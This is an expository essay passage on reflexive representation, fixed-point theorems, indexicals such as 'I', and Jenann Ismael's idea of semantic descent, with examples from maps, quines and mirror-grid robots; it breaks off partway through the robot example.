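# Reflexivity, Fixed Points and Semantic Descent in Agents That Model Themselves

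## What are reflexivity, fixed points and semantic levels?

A representation is reflexive if it is about itself or changes the fact it is about. Philosophers of mind encounter reflexivity in thoughts such as "I am thinking now", logicians in sentences about their own truth, and social scientists in forecasts that people hear and act on. An agent that models the world can hardly avoid it, because the agent, its beliefs and its plans are all part of the world, and a complete model would have to include itself. In the narrow sense, a *reflexive thought* is a thought about itself, or about the state or act of having it.

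When a map of a shopping centre hangs inside the centre, one spot on the map stands for the place where the map hangs. A "you are here" dot usually marks that spot.

The sentence "This sentence contains five words" is about itself and is true. Replacing "five" with "six" makes it false, but it is still about itself.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a poll giving one candidate 60 percent of the vote. Some of the candidate's supporters decide they can safely stay home, some undecided voters back the likely winner, and the candidate's share on election day is not 60 percent.

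Unlike the map and the sentence, the poll changes its subject matter when people read it. Similar problems can arise even without publication. *Reflexive Measurement* (Michelson, 2023) points out that people who know researchers are studying them often act in ways that make the measurements unreliable.

### Representation as a relation

Representation links items in a medium, such as marks on paper, words or brain states, to the things they stand for. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*, uses "medium" broadly, for any collection of states that have contents, together with a process that leads from one state to another. Telephone networks and the signalling pathways in a cell both qualify.

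In *Self-reference and Logic*, the logician Thomas Bolander (2005) treats reference as a mathematical relation. Let R be the set of all pairs (a, b) such that a refers to b. The domain of R is the set of items that refer, and its range is the set of things they refer to. If the items are the phrases "small car" and "big car" and the things are cars, the domain and range have no members in common, so neither phrase can refer to itself. Self-reference requires the two sets to overlap, so that some of the items that refer are also among the things referred to.

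Overlap alone does not produce self-reference. Bolander's example is a robot that moves blocks and stores its beliefs as a list of sentences, such as "the black box is on the floor". To keep track of what it believes, the robot needs a sentence about that sentence, and perhaps another about the new one, and so on. Each new sentence is about the one before it, and none is about itself. But if the robot forms a belief about *all* its beliefs, for instance that none of them is mistaken, that belief is also about itself. Bolander proves the general case: if every item that refers is also among the things referred to, and some item a refers to all of those things, then a refers to itself. An agent that can generalise about all its own representations can therefore produce self-reference without anyone intending it.

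Self-reference can also pass through another item. Webster's dictionary of 1828 uses "recover" to define "regain" and "regain" to define "recover", so each word leads back to itself through the other. Bolander calls this indirect self-reference and draws it as a cycle in a graph, whereas direct self-reference is a loop from an item to itself.

### Three kinds of fixed point

A fixed point of a function f is a value x that f leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. The function 1 + x/2 has one fixed point, 2. The function x² has two, 0 and 1, and x + 1 has none. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, f(x) = 9x/5 + 32, has one fixed point, −40, so −40°C and −40°F are the same temperature.

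The idea of a fixed point carries over from functions to relations. Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, a summary of a book published in 2007, counts R(x, y) as a fixed point when x and y are the same thing. At such a point the distinction between what represents and what is represented breaks down, and swapping one for the other cannot turn a truth into a falsehood. But the same text introduces representation as an *irreflexive* relation, one that nothing bears to itself, and an irreflexive relation has no fixed points. The two statements are consistent only if irreflexivity describes the usual case, such as a word representing a car, and fixed points are exceptions that occur when the thing doing the representing is part of the domain it represents. Ismael's word for fixed points, "degeneracy", suggests this reading, since mathematicians call a case degenerate when things that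 are normally distinct coincide.

The literature on self-modelling agents uses "fixed point" for three things, and arguments that work for one of them often fail for another.

An item *a* *represents itself* when the pair (a, a) belongs to the representation relation. A map contains such a point if and only if it hangs in the area it shows. Whether such an item exists depends on where the medium is and what it covers, not on whether an equation has a solution.

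*A sentence equivalent to a claim about itself.* Choose a property of sentences, P, say that of having fewer than ten words. From any sentence S one can then build a new sentence, the claim that S has P. "Snow is white" turns into "'Snow is white' has fewer than ten words". A fixed point of this operation is a sentence that is true exactly when the claim built from it is true:

S ↔ P("S")

Bolander constructs such a sentence by writing "This sentence has property P" as P(t), where t is a term that refers to the whole sentence. The condition then becomes P(t) ↔ P("P(t)"). The two sides are different strings of symbols, and only their truth values have to agree. The equivalence alone doesn't determine what that truth value is. "This sentence is true" can be true or false without contradiction, while the Liar, "This sentence is not true", cannot be either without contradiction.

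Some beliefs and forecasts come true when someone holds or announces them. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0 in rain is certain that it will stay dry, and someone with credence 0.7 thinks rain rather likely. Let x be a forecast, or a credence that people share, and let the *response function* f(x) be the outcome that results once they have heard the forecast or hold the credence. The forecast is right exactly when f(x) = x, that is, when x is a fixed point of f. Suppose a bank's depositors share a credence that the bank will fail this week. If they are sure it will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, and if they are sure it will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Both 0 and 1 are therefore fixed points, and someone who studies the bank's accounts carefully may find no reason to favour either.

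### When must a fixed point exist?

Forecasts and credences are numbers in the interval [0,1], so a simple theorem applies. *Every continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1] has at least one fixed point.* "Continuous" means, roughly, that the graph has no jumps.

The proof uses the gap between outcome and forecast, g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f takes values from 0 to 1, g(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. If either equals 0, that endpoint is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. As the difference of two continuous functions, g is also continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 at some point c between 0 and 1. Then f(c) − c = 0, so f(c) = c. Geometrically, the graph of f is an unbroken curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal y = x.

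The proof requires continuity, and a discontinuous function may have no fixed point. Let f(x) = 1 for x below ½ and f(x) = 0 for x at or above ½. A fixed point must be a value of f, so it could only be 0 or 1, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. Drivers would produce this function if they all avoided a ring road when the radio put the probability of a jam at ½ or more, and all took it when the radio put the probability lower. Any probability the radio announced would then be wrong.

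The theorem also doesn't determine how many fixed points there are (for f(x) = x, every number is a fixed point) or guarantee that trial and error will find one. For example, if a forecast of x leads to the outcome f(x) = 1 − x, the only fixed point is ½. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 and then always announces the previous outcome will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

Brouwer's theorem extends the result to several quantities at once. If a region of n-dimensional space is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then every continuous function from the region to itself has a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem covers functions that assign to each point x in such a region a set f(x) of points in the region. If every f(x) is nonempty and convex, and the function's graph is closed, which rules out certain kinds of jump, then some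 x belongs to its own set f(x).

### Semantic levels, tokens and indexicals

Logicians call a language under discussion the *object language* and the language used to discuss it the *metalanguage*. In a German grammar written in English, German is the object language and English is the metalanguage. The two can also be parts of one language. For example, the English sentence "'Snow is white' is true" is about another English sentence, "Snow is white", which is about snow.

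The step can be repeated. Ismael describes a hierarchy of *semantic levels*, in which the items at each level represent the items at the level below. In Ismael's museum example, the portraits represent people, and the numbers in the catalogue represent the portraits. In Bertrand Russell's theory of types, each language serves as a metalanguage for the one beneath it. The philosopher W. V. Quine called the move from talking about things to talking about the words for them *semantic ascent*. The sentence "This sentence contains five words" does not fit neatly on any one level, because it describes its own words.

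Whether such a sentence is true can depend on which inscription of it we mean. *Types and Tokens*, David Liebesman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count *types*, and four if we count *tokens*, the individual inscriptions. The distinction goes back to C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page has about twenty "the"s although English has only one word "the". Every token of "This sentence contains five words" is true, but a token of "This inscription is in chalk" is true on a blackboard and false in a printed book. We can't decide whether it is true by looking at the type, which isn't made of chalk or ink. An account of reflexive thought therefore has to specify which occurrence of a thought it is about.

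The word "this" is an *indexical*, an expression whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Other examples are "I", "here", "now", "today" and "you". When John and Mary each say "I am hungry", they use the same sentence type, but each refers to a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* describes the usual account of this, which is due to David Kaplan. The word "I" has a single *character*, a fixed rule that every competent speaker knows, and the rule yields a different *content* in each context. An ambiguous word such as "bank" instead has a few separate meanings that no single rule connects.

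Kaplan also distinguished pure indexicals from demonstratives. "I" picks out the speaker whether or not the speaker points at anyone, whereas "that" needs a pointing gesture or an intention to give it an object. "This sentence" is closer to a demonstrative, since a teacher can say it while pointing at another sentence on the board. Ismael avoids this difficulty with a special use of "I" that refers by rule to the utterance in which it occurs, as in "I contain four words". Because the utterance is both what refers and what is referred to, anyone who knows the rule is certain to find the object and cannot doubt that it exists. The ordinary "I" is less simple because it refers to a person, and a person is distinct from the thoughts he or she has.

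Ismael proposed *semantic descent*, the opposite of Quine's ascent, as a move from a representation down to the thing it represents. James Dow's 2008 review, reposted in *Two Reviews of "The Situated Self" by J. T. Ismael* (2010), quotes the 2007 book on "devices of semantic descent", whose main job is not to carry information about objects but "to wire ideas into the architecture" of the mind. Ismael used the term again in the 2011 article *Reflexivity, Fixed Points, and Semantic Descent* and in the précis of the same year. The proposal rests on the fixed points of the representation relation. Ordinarily, a thinker who asks what a representation stands for gets only another representation, a description or a name. In a reflexive thought, the thing represented is the thought itself, which the thinker already has, so the thinker can pass from the representation to the thing and back without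 any further description. Ismael holds that a mind uses such points to attach the rest of its picture to the world, much as a visitor to a shopping centre uses the "you are here" dot to line up the map with the corridors.

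## How can a thought be about itself without an endless regress?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that a thought cannot be about itself. He held that when people comment on their own conduct, the comment is never about itself. They can add a second comment about the first, but then no comment is about the second. Ryle compared a thought about itself to an arm that grasps itself.

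Half a century earlier, in 1899, the American philosopher Josiah Royce had described a similar series made of copies. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, by a map historian at Mapping as Process, reprints the passage. Someone levels a patch of English ground and draws on it a map of England that is exact in every detail. The map is now part of England, so it must contain a picture of itself. That picture must contain a smaller one, and the series never reaches a last map. Royce used the example to show how one simple plan can produce an infinite series. He admitted that nobody could draw the map, but he did not think the idea was absurd. The example still raises a worry for anyone who hopes that an agent can represent itself, because no brain or computer has room for infinitely many copies.

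### The place that lies under its own image

Royce's regress arises only if the map must show every detail. Ordinary maps leave out most of what is on the ground, and a map can leave itself out and still be good. Mapping as Process criticises Alfred Korzybski, who coined the slogan "the map is not the territory", for treating Royce's imaginary map as a guide to what maps and languages are like.

Even if we keep the demand, we can calculate where the smaller maps lie. Replace England with a straight line 1,000 metres long. A map of it on a scale of 1:100 is 10 metres long. Lay the map along the line, starting at the 300-metre mark. The image of place x then lies at

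f(x) = 300 + x/100

A place lies under its own image when f(x) = x. That gives 0.99x = 300, so x = 303.0303… metres, and there is no other solution. The smaller maps close in on this place:

| Map | Starts at (m) | Ends at (m) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 310 | 10 m |
| 2 | 303 | 303.1 | 10 cm |
| 3 | 303.03 | 303.031 | 1 mm |
| 4 | 303.0303 | 303.03031 | 0.01 mm |

Royce had noticed this too, and wrote that the maps would cluster around a "limiting point". Stefan Banach published the general theorem in 1922. A function is a *contraction* if it shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y| for some k below 1. For the map, k is 1/100. A contraction that takes a closed interval into itself has exactly one fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly from any starting point in the interval gives values that converge to it. Starting from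 0, we get 300, 303, 303.03 and so on. The theorem doesn't cover the forecaster's function 1 − x, which leaves distances unchanged.

The mapmaker puts a dot at 303.03 metres to mark "you are here" for someone standing there. The dot represents the place where it lies, and nobody has to draw map 2 or any of the others. A dot two millimetres wide would cover map 3 and everything inside it. The dot is right only as long as the map stays where it is. If someone slides the map to the 500-metre mark, the dot still represents the place at 303.03 metres, which is now 200 metres away.

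### Copying a machine that contains a blueprint

A dot can locate the map without reproducing it, but a machine that builds copies of itself needs more than a pointer to itself. The mathematician John von Neumann studied such machines in the late 1940s and early 1950s. If the machine works from a blueprint and its copy needs one too, it looks as though the blueprint must include a drawing of itself.

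Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a blueprint that shows every part of the machine except the blueprint itself. The machine consists of a builder, a copier and a controller. On a signal from the controller, the builder reads the blueprint and makes a new builder, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the blueprint mark by mark, without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. The machine uses one blueprint in two ways, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

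The trick also works in English:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes the whole instruction out again. It doesn't contain a quotation of itself, only of its first half, and the first half explains how to get the rest. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*, after W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

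```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the blueprint, a string, under the name `s`. In the string, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` a new line and `%%` a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the string and prints the result, which is the program's own two lines.

Quines are not a peculiarity of Python. Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem*, from 1938, guarantees them in every general-purpose programming language, along with much else. Let F be any computable procedure that turns programs into programs. Kleene proved that there is always a program e that behaves exactly like F(e). The proof has three steps:

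1. For any program y, let s(y) be the program that, given an input x, runs y on y's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on x.
2. Writing down s(y) is a mechanical task, and so is applying F to it. Some program v therefore outputs F(s(y)) when given y.
3. Let e be s(v). Given x, e runs v on v's own text, gets F(s(v)), which is F(e), and runs that on x. So e and F(e) do the same thing.

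If F(e) is the program that prints the text of e, then e prints its own text, so it is a quine. More generally, a programmer can write a program as though it had its own text available, and the theorem supplies a program that works that way.

Here e is a fixed point only in its behaviour, since e and F(e) may be quite different texts. The fixed point may also be useless. If F(e) runs e and adds 1 to the result, then e and F(e) can behave alike only if neither ever produces a number, because no number equals itself plus 1.

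### Thoughts about every thought

Ryle's complaint was about acts of thinking, and a map is not one. Gilbert Harman argued in 2006 that thoughts can usefully refer to themselves. Hill (2006), in *Harman on self referential thoughts*, agreed that such thoughts exist and are useful. Hill gives the example of the thought that every thought, including this one, has a logical structure, and is sure that this thought exists because Hill has had it several times.

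Someone on Ryle's side could reply that Hill had only a thought about all *other* thoughts. But we can infer from Hill's thought that it has a logical structure itself, and we couldn't infer that from the narrower thought. The narrower thought also brings back the endless series, because we would need a second thought to cover the first and a third to cover the second. Hill calls the self-referential thought useful because without it we couldn't state the whole truth about what thoughts are like.

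Ryle's argument does apply to a comment that can't be made until its subject is finished. For example, a reviewer can't quote the last line of a review before writing that line. But a general claim can be about instances that don't exist yet, and a rule such as the one for "I" can give a word its reference as soon as someone uses it.

### What a complete description leaves out

A program that prints its own text need not identify the text as its own, since it could print another program's text in the same way. People can be in a similar position, as John Perry described in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper, but he stopped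 to fix the sack only when he thought "I am making a mess".

More description doesn't help. *Self Knowledge and Self Reference* (Howell, 2006) discusses another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a full account of the library, and still not know who or where he is. He can also think "I am lost" before he has read anything. So descriptive knowledge seems neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking of oneself as "I". Looking inward for a self to point at doesn't help either. As Howell notes, David Hume tried this and found only perceptions of heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure.

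David Lewis gave the problem a precise form, also in 1979. Two gods live in the same world. One stands on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other stands on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every fact about what the world is like, but neither knows which god he is. If the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, the gods have nothing left to learn, because they have already narrowed the possibilities down to one world, w. Lewis proposed that the content is a set of possible *individuals*, which we can write as pairs of a world and someone in it. Each god still has two possibilities open:

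(w, the god on the tallest mountain) and (w, the god on the coldest mountain)

No fact about w rules out either pair, since w is in both. Lewis called beliefs of this kind *de se*, "about oneself". To believe something de se is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as being on the tallest mountain. Ismael similarly treats self-location as a mapping that ties one's present experience to a person, a place and a moment in one's picture of the world.

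Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that "I" is special. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), they argue that Perry's shopper is an ordinary case of failing to recognise that two names or descriptions stand for the same thing, as when Lois Lane doesn't realise that Clark Kent is Superman. But Lois needs only the information that Clark Kent is Superman, whereas telling Perry that the man with the torn sack is John Perry would help only if he already knew that he himself was John Perry.

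Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they deny that every action needs an "I"-thought. *Me, Again* (Ismael 2010) develops an earlier example of Perry's that supports this. The people of Z-land never travel and never talk to outsiders. They report "rain today" without naming a place, and they reach for their umbrellas. Their beliefs are about the weather in Z-land, although no part of those beliefs stands for Z-land. They need to represent their location only when they begin to travel or hear reports from elsewhere. Likewise, an agent whose information was always about itself could act without representing itself. Perry's shopper does need to represent himself, because his information could be about other shoppers in the supermarket.

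### Two contents of "I am tired"

In *Reference and Reflexivity* (2001), Perry assigned more than one content to a single utterance. Suppose Anna says "I am tired" at noon on 3 May, and call her utterance u.

- Referential content: Anna is tired at noon on 3 May.
- Reflexive content: the person who produces u is tired at the time of u.

The referential content is only about the things that the words refer to, while the reflexive content is about the utterance itself. Someone who hears u through a wall and doesn't recognise the voice grasps the reflexive content and learns that whoever spoke is tired. If the listener then finds out that Anna spoke, and when, they can work out the referential content. If Ben tells Anna at noon, "You are tired," his utterance has the same referential content as hers, which is why they agree. But the reflexive content of his utterance is different, because it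 is that the person addressed in Ben's utterance is tired.

The reflexive content of u still doesn't capture everything. Anna might hear a recording of u and believe that the person who produced it was tired, without recognising her own voice. To think of u reflexively, she has to think of it as the utterance she is making. Thinking of it as "the utterance Anna made at noon on 3 May" is not enough, even though that description picks out the same event.

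### Objections to token-reflexive analyses

Hans Reichenbach had already defined indexicals in terms of the utterances that contain them in *Elements of Symbolic Logic* (1947). He took "I" to mean the same as "the person who utters this token". J. J. C. Smart similarly analyzed "now" as "simultaneous with this utterance".

Quentin Smith's *The Impossibility of Token-Reflexive Analyses* (1986) poses a dilemma for phrases offered as synonyms of words like "I". If a token of "I" refers to itself, its reference differs from that of the phrase meant to analyse it. If the token doesn't refer to itself, it has no token-reflexive meaning to analyse. Smith applied the same dilemma to John Searle, who had tried to improve on Reichenbach by letting "now" *show* its connection with its own utterance without stating it.

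One version of the theory avoids the dilemma by not treating "I" as synonymous with a longer phrase. García-Carpintero (1998), in *Indexicals as Token-Reflexives*, attaches a rule to the word type, under which any token of "I" refers to the person who produced that token. The token helps determine the reference, but it refers to a person. Smith's argument therefore counts against translating "I" into a longer phrase, but not against rules of this sort.

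The rule has to apply to events rather than objects. García-Carpintero gives the example of a "back soon" note that is put on the same office door many times. If the piece of paper were the token, we couldn't tell which absence "soon" was about. But each use of the note is a separate event with its own time.

David Kaplan objected that token-reflexive theories undermine logic because utterances take time, so even the classical rule "P, therefore P" can fail. Someone who begins saying "It is now before noon, therefore it is now before noon" one second before noon will have a true premise and a false conclusion. García-Carpintero accepts this result and changes the test of validity. Instead of relying on repeated words, he requires that competent speakers be able to tell, from their knowledge of the language alone, that the premise and conclusion have the same content. "If that is older than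 that, then the former is older than the latter" passes because "the former" and "the latter" refer to the same things as the two uses of "that". Radulescu, in *Token-Reflexivity and Repetition*, also concedes that the classical rule fails, and offers three replacements that preserve a useful notion of validity. Mathematics is unaffected because its sentences don't contain words like "now".

Predelli (2006), in *The problem with token-reflexivity*, considers some of the traditional objections ineffective but argues that token-reflexive theories make too many sentences analytic, that is, true by virtue of meaning alone. Every utterance of "I am uttering something" is true, so a theory that looks only at utterances risks counting the sentence as analytic, although it reports an ordinary fact that might not have held. Predelli finds a similar fault among Kaplan's followers, who evaluate sentences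 only in "proper" contexts, in which the speaker is at the relevant place at the relevant time. "I am here now" can't be false in those contexts, yet someone who records "I am not here now" on an answering machine seems to leave callers a true message.

### A symbol for the sentence that contains it

Ismael writes the special "I" in "I contain four words" as [I]. [I] refers to the whole sentence, whereas the ordinary "I" refers to the speaker, and Ismael takes Reichenbach's token-reflexive "I" to refer only to the word itself. So "[I] contain four words" is true, but it would be false if "I" referred to the speaker or to the single word "I".

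Ismael uses an example about a favourite sentence to bring out what is unusual about [I]. Start with an ordinary sentence, D:

Sentence 23 is Jenann's one favourite sentence.

Suppose that sentence 23 is the opening line of a novel and that D is true. Now replace the subject of D with a quotation of D. Call the result D*:

"Sentence 23 is Jenann's one favourite sentence" is Jenann's one favourite sentence.

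D* is about D and no longer about the novel. Since Jenann has only one favourite, D* is false. (If her favourite is some third sentence, both are false.)

Making the same replacement in "[I] am Jenann's one favourite sentence" changes neither what the sentence is about nor its truth value, because [I] already refers to that sentence. The rule for [I] thus guarantees the fixed-point equivalence S ↔ P("S"). D would also pass the test if someone numbered D itself 23, but renumbering the list would undo that.

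Quotation is still no substitute for [I], because replacing [I] with a quotation of the sentence produces a new sentence about the old one, not about itself. A sentence can't quote itself in full, since the quotation alone would be longer than the sentence. The replacement can even change the truth value when the sentence describes a property of a particular token. "[I] am in chalk" is true when written in chalk on a blackboard, but "'[I] am in chalk' is in chalk" is false when printed in a book, whether the quotation refers to the ink on the page or to the sentence type. Other substitutes for [I] can also fail. "I contain four words" is true, but "This sentence contains four words" is false because it has five.

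The security of [I] has a drawback, as Elizabeth Anscombe's objection to Descartes shows. Descartes argued that he could not doubt the existence of the "I" that was thinking. In Ismael's reconstruction of the objection, a purely reflexive "I" guarantees only the existence of the thought in which it occurs. Descartes needed it to guarantee a thinker who outlasts that thought and has others.

Ismael explains how the ordinary "I" refers to one person across many thoughts by comparing it with "here" and "today". A traveller has to keep track of places to know whether yesterday's "here" and today's "here" refer to the same place, but nobody keeps track of selves to connect yesterday's "I" with today's. Ismael suggests that we produce tokens of "I" and substitute them freely for one another. This is safe because each of us normally does it only with our own thoughts, so the way the thoughts are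 connected keeps the reference constant. A child can say "I liked the ice cream yesterday and I want some more" without any concept of a self.

### Using "I" without looking for its referent

If thinkers had to consult a rule for "I", that rule could start a regress of its own. *Guarantee and Reflexivity* (Echeverri 2020) starts from Oedipus, who thought "The solver of the Sphinx's riddle killed Laius" without realising that he himself had solved the riddle. After the prophet Tiresias told him, he thought "I killed Laius". Both thoughts are about Oedipus, but only the second is self-conscious. Echeverri calls the difference a guarantee. Oedipus can sensibly wonder whether "the solver of the Sphinx's riddle" refers to him while he has the first thought, but he can't coherently wonder whether "I" does while he has the second.

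The guarantee covers only what "I" refers to, and the rest of the thought may still be wrong. Someone who sees a blue shirt in a mirror and thinks "I am wearing a blue shirt" may be looking at another person's reflection. The thought is then mistaken about who is wearing the shirt, but "I" still refers to the thinker.

Echeverri explains the guarantee by a rule that a token of "I" in a thinking stands for the subject of that thinking. John Campbell has objected to any such description because thinkers who represented themselves as "the subject of this thinking" could always ask, "But am I the subject of this thinking?" To answer, they would seem to need another "I"-thought, which would raise the same question.

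According to Echeverri, the regress arises only if thinkers consult the rule, and they don't. Thinking "I" is a basic mental act that involves no search for a referent, unlike baking a cake, which involves breaking eggs and mixing the ingredients. Echeverri adds that a thought counts as an "I"-thought only if the thinker is disposed to act on it without first working out whom it refers to. Someone who thinks "I have a headache", for example, must be disposed to take a painkiller without first finding out whose headache it is.

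Anscombe imagined people who seem to follow a reflexive rule without being self-conscious. They all have an "A" on the inside of one wrist, and they use "A" to report their own actions. But they can look at the wrong wrist and mistake someone else for themselves. Echeverri replies that following the rule for "A" requires looking at a wrist, whereas following the rule for "I" doesn't involve looking at anything. Anscombe's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an account of self-reference that posits a basic act of self-reference seems to assume what it is meant to explain. Echeverri accepts that the act remains unexplained, but argues that some mental capacities have to be basic, because otherwise every explanation would need a further one.

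Palmira (2022), in *Questions of Reference and the Reflexivity of First-Person Thought*, denies that the rule can explain the guarantee. García-Carpintero (2024), in *The Real Guarantee in De Se thought*, agrees that the guarantee is distinctive but explains it differently. There is some reason to doubt that the rule explains the guarantee, because Echeverri's account relies heavily on how the thinker is wired, specifically on the missing search and the readiness to act. Echeverri counts this wiring as part of following the rule, but a critic could say that the wiring produces the guarantee and the rule only describes the result.

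## What is semantic descent?

Semantic ascent is Quine's term for moving from talking about things to talking about the words for them, as when a speaker goes from "Snow is white" to "'Snow is white' is true". Quine recommended it in *Word and Object* (1960) for disputes that have stalled. If one philosopher insists that there are miles and another replies that there are only roads of various lengths, they can at least agree that there is a word "mile" and discuss how it works. Ascent also lets a speaker endorse many statements without repeating them, as in "Everything the witness said is true".

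A speaker can repeat the move as often as they like:

| Level | Item | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Snow | Nothing |
| 1 | "Snow is white" | Snow |
| 2 | "'Snow is white' is true" | The sentence on level 1 |
| 3 | "The sentence on level 2 contains five words" | The sentence on level 2 |

It is easy to get back from level 2 to level 1. Calling "Snow is white" true amounts to calling snow white, so anyone who accepts the level 2 sentence "'Snow is white' is true" can drop the inner quotation marks and the words "is true". But this step only leads from one sentence to another, so it can't reach level 0, which contains actual snow.

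Semantic descent moves from a representation all the way to the thing it represents. According to Ismael, the rules of a language permit this step at the fixed points of the representation relation.

### A sentence on two levels

To check whether "Snow is white" is true, a reader has to know what "snow" refers to and then look at some. "'Snow is white' contains three words" is easier to check because the quotation puts a copy of the subject on the page, but the subject is still a different sentence, one level down. In "[I] contain four words", [I] refers to the whole sentence, so a reader who has read the sentence already has its subject and can count the words.

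A sentence of this kind would have to occupy two neighbouring levels of the table at once, which is why Ismael calls the case degenerate. A quadratic equation can be degenerate in a similar way. Quadratics usually have two different roots, as x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has 2 and 3, but x² − 4x + 4 = 0 is still a quadratic even though both its roots are 2.

Ismael's 2011 article aims to explain the special properties of reflexive thoughts while avoiding complaints like Ryle's. In the table's terms, Ryle considered only comments one level above their subject and overlooked comments that belong to both levels.

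A sentence like "[I] contain four words" is of little use on its own because it conveys nothing about the rest of the world. A reflexive sentence becomes useful when its descriptive half locates it in relation to other things. In one of Ismael's examples, an utterance gives its own time as midnight on 18 August 2007. The speaker can already identify the utterance, and the date has a known relation to every other date, so anyone who accepts the sentence can work out that Mozart was born 251 years ago and that Elvis Presley died about 30 years ago. Ismael calls thoughts of this kind *self-locating*. The descriptive half can be wrong, since the speaker may have mistaken the date, even though the reflexive half always refers to the utterance itself.

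Ismael compares this use of fixed points to calibrating one scale against another. Suppose we know that −40 is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that 5 Celsius degrees cover the same range as 9 Fahrenheit degrees. Then 20°C is 60 Celsius degrees, or 108 Fahrenheit degrees, above that point, so it equals 68°F. Without the ratio, we could convert only −40.

### From a map to a route

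Suppose that Lena, a visitor to a hospital, has memorised the plan of one floor. A straight corridor runs north from the lift, passing the pharmacy at 30 metres and the chapel at 50 metres. Lena wants to get to the pharmacy, but she has lost track of where she is. She can work out that someone at the lift should walk 30 metres north and someone at the chapel 20 metres south. She can do the same for every other spot on the floor, so she has hundreds of correct routes and no reason to follow any of them. A more detailed plan wouldn't help her, just as a full account of the library didn't help Lingens.

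Then she reads the sign on the door and thinks, "This is the chapel." In effect, she has put a dot on the plan at 50 metres. Only the routes that start at the chapel now matter. She can see the lift at one end of the corridor, so that way is south, and she starts walking. After 5 metres, she has to move the dot to 45 metres, with 15 metres to go. Information also flows from the corridor to the plan. If Lena sees a barrier, she can add it to the plan and look for a way round.

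The plan may also show a 60-metre path to the pharmacy through a garden. With the dot in place, Lena can compare how long the two routes are, but she still has to decide whether the garden is worth an extra 40 metres. Ismael offered semantic descent to address how we know our own minds, how words such as "I" and "now" work, and whether some well-known arguments for dualism (the view that minds are not physical) succeed. Ismael did not offer it as a theory of rational choice.

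*The Situated Self* treats the human mind as an agent with such a plan inside it. Simple organisms turn stimulation into movement through loops of sensing and acting. In Ismael's account, a self-modelling mind has an additional loop that combines separate streams of sensory information into one model of the world. The model separates how the world is from where the agent is, and the agent has to keep filling in its own position. A complete version of the dot would be a thought such as "All this is how things seem to Lena, outside the chapel, on Tuesday afternoon".

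A "You are here" dot works only if it is in the right place on the map. In *Abusing One's Position*, Price (2012) recalls standing beside a couple at an airport map. The man found the red dot and the words "You are here" in the key next to the map, and concluded that he and his companion were completely off the map. The dot in the key is the same type of symbol as the dot on the map, but it only explains what the symbol means.

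Besides the dot, Lena used the plan's distances and needed the lift to tell north from south. Rupert (2007), in *The Situated Self*, a review of the book of that name, argues that Ismael underestimates the need for such additional information. Ismael acknowledges that a single point of contact calibrates two spaces completely only if everything else in them can be identified by its relation to such points. Rupert replies that an agent with a dot but no way to convert distances in experience into distances in the world doesn't know how the two arrangements correspond. This is the same problem as the missing ratio of 5 to 9. Ismael reasonably leaves some of the problem to scientists who study how the brain controls movement, but this means that much of the connection between the map and the world depends on something other than the fixed point.

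Rupert also asks what makes something in Lena's head a dot. On Rupert's reading of the book, it is a dot because, when it is attached to a location, her body moves from there in a way that makes sense given what she wants. But this account assumes that her desire for the pharmacy is already about the pharmacy, and the book was supposed to help explain how mental states come to be about anything. Also, much thinking, such as constructing a scientific theory, doesn't guide the thinker's movements.

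In *Responses to Symposiasts*, Ismael (2011) answers part of this objection by distinguishing two kinds of content. A frog's inner image of a fly represents the fly in the modest sense that it keeps track of flies. Judgments and inferences have content in a richer sense, which Ismael thinks requires language and the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A desire to reach a door could have the modest kind of content, but the scientist's theory needs the richer kind, and Ismael accepts that self-modelling can't supply it.

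### Robots that find themselves in mirrors

Lena's dot was a thought with "this" in it. In a footnote to the précis, Ismael allows that a system could instead have the rule for the dot built into the way it works, without representing the rule. In *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, a contribution to the symposium, Teller (2012) designs imaginary robots to show how much a system can do this way. The robots move around a grid with mirrors on all sides, so each can see all the robots, including itself. Each has its own colour, and only one moves at a time. A message board displays instructions such as "Red robot: move to the square occupied by the green robot".

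A robot that reads this instruction proceeds as follows:

1. It stamps its feet, and its camera reports the colour of the robot that is stamping. If the colour is red, the robot carries on, and otherwise it ignores the instruction.
2. The camera reports that the green robot is at F11.
3. The robot stamps again, and the camera reports that the stamping robot is at B5.
4. The robot calculates the way from B5 to F11, which is six squares forward and four to the right, and moves.

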